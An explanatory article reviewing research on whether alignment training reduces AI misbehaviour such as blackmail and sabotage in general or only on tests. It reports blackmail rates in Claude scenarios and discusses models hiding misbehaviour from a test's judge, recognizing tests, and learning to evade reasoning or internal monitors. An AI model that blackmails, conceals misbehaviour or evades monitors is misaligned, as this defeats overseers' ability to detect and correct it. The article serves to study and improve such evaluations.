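The explanations clearly mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice examples, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate on the tests was 19%. But the advice examples also differed from the tests in who faced the dilemma, so the comparison does not show whether the explanations or the unfamiliar situations made the improvement carry over to the audit.

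Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through further training.

### How far the improvements carry over

Training against known failures can have broad effects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train a model against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder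 for a fix that suited only one of them to succeed. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

Experience with Anthropic's own models has been less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside these models, wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The two assessments are compatible, because a method can carry over to several related tests and still fail in a situation unlike any of them.

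### Three explanations for a better score

Suppose a model's misbehaviour on a test falls from 22% to 3% after training. The model may misbehave less in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. It may also misbehave as often as before, but in ways the test's judge does not notice. The score is 3% in each case, but other measurements would differ, as in this invented example.

| What the training did | Test score | Rate in unfamiliar situations | Rate an investigator finds in the test runs |
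|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced misbehaviour in general | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Reduced it only in situations like the test | 3% | 20% | 3% |
| Made it less visible | 3% | 3% | 20% |

The second row is selective removal, where the test determines which failures count as loud. The third is conversion. A mixture is also possible, for example if a model behaves better in half of the situations and hides its misbehaviour in the rest.

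Tests in unfamiliar situations can show whether an improvement is general, if developers have not trained on them or used them to choose between training methods. The separate audits in the Claude experiments served this purpose. These audits would not be enough if the model could recognize that it was being tested, because it might then behave well even in unfamiliar tests but differently with real users.

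A model can recognize a test if it has read about it. Kutasov and colleagues ruled this out by using models whose original training took place before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A model might still notice that a story is contrived. Researchers could test for this by keeping the temptation the same and changing only the details that make the situation look artificial. If the model misbehaved more as the scenario became more realistic, the original test underestimated its misbehaviour. Records of ordinary use would be even better evidence, but they rarely contain serious temptations.

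An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. The model might do this less in a real office, but a company could also give its assistant a different name.

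To find hidden misbehaviour, an investigator needs evidence beyond the model's own reports. If an agent reports that it completed a task as instructed, the investigator can check the system's records of what it did. For a written answer, the investigator can give an expert the full source and plenty of time, then compare the expert's judgement with the ordinary rater's. Wen and colleagues found the errors that raters had accepted in a similar way, by comparing the raters' decisions with known correct answers.

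Lindsey warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training a model against a monitor could make problems even harder to catch if the model learns to avoid detection instead of the behaviour itself.

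Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity. These monitors need to be tested on misbehaviour that arose by itself as well as on planted examples. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that detected flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. On incorrect programs from their own RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. This may be because the first model had learned to insert flaws when given a signal, while the second may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

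Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this describes its performance on those tests and does not guarantee that it is safe in every situation. A test with a limited number of runs can also miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 1% of such dilemmas, a test with 300 independent runs would still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing.
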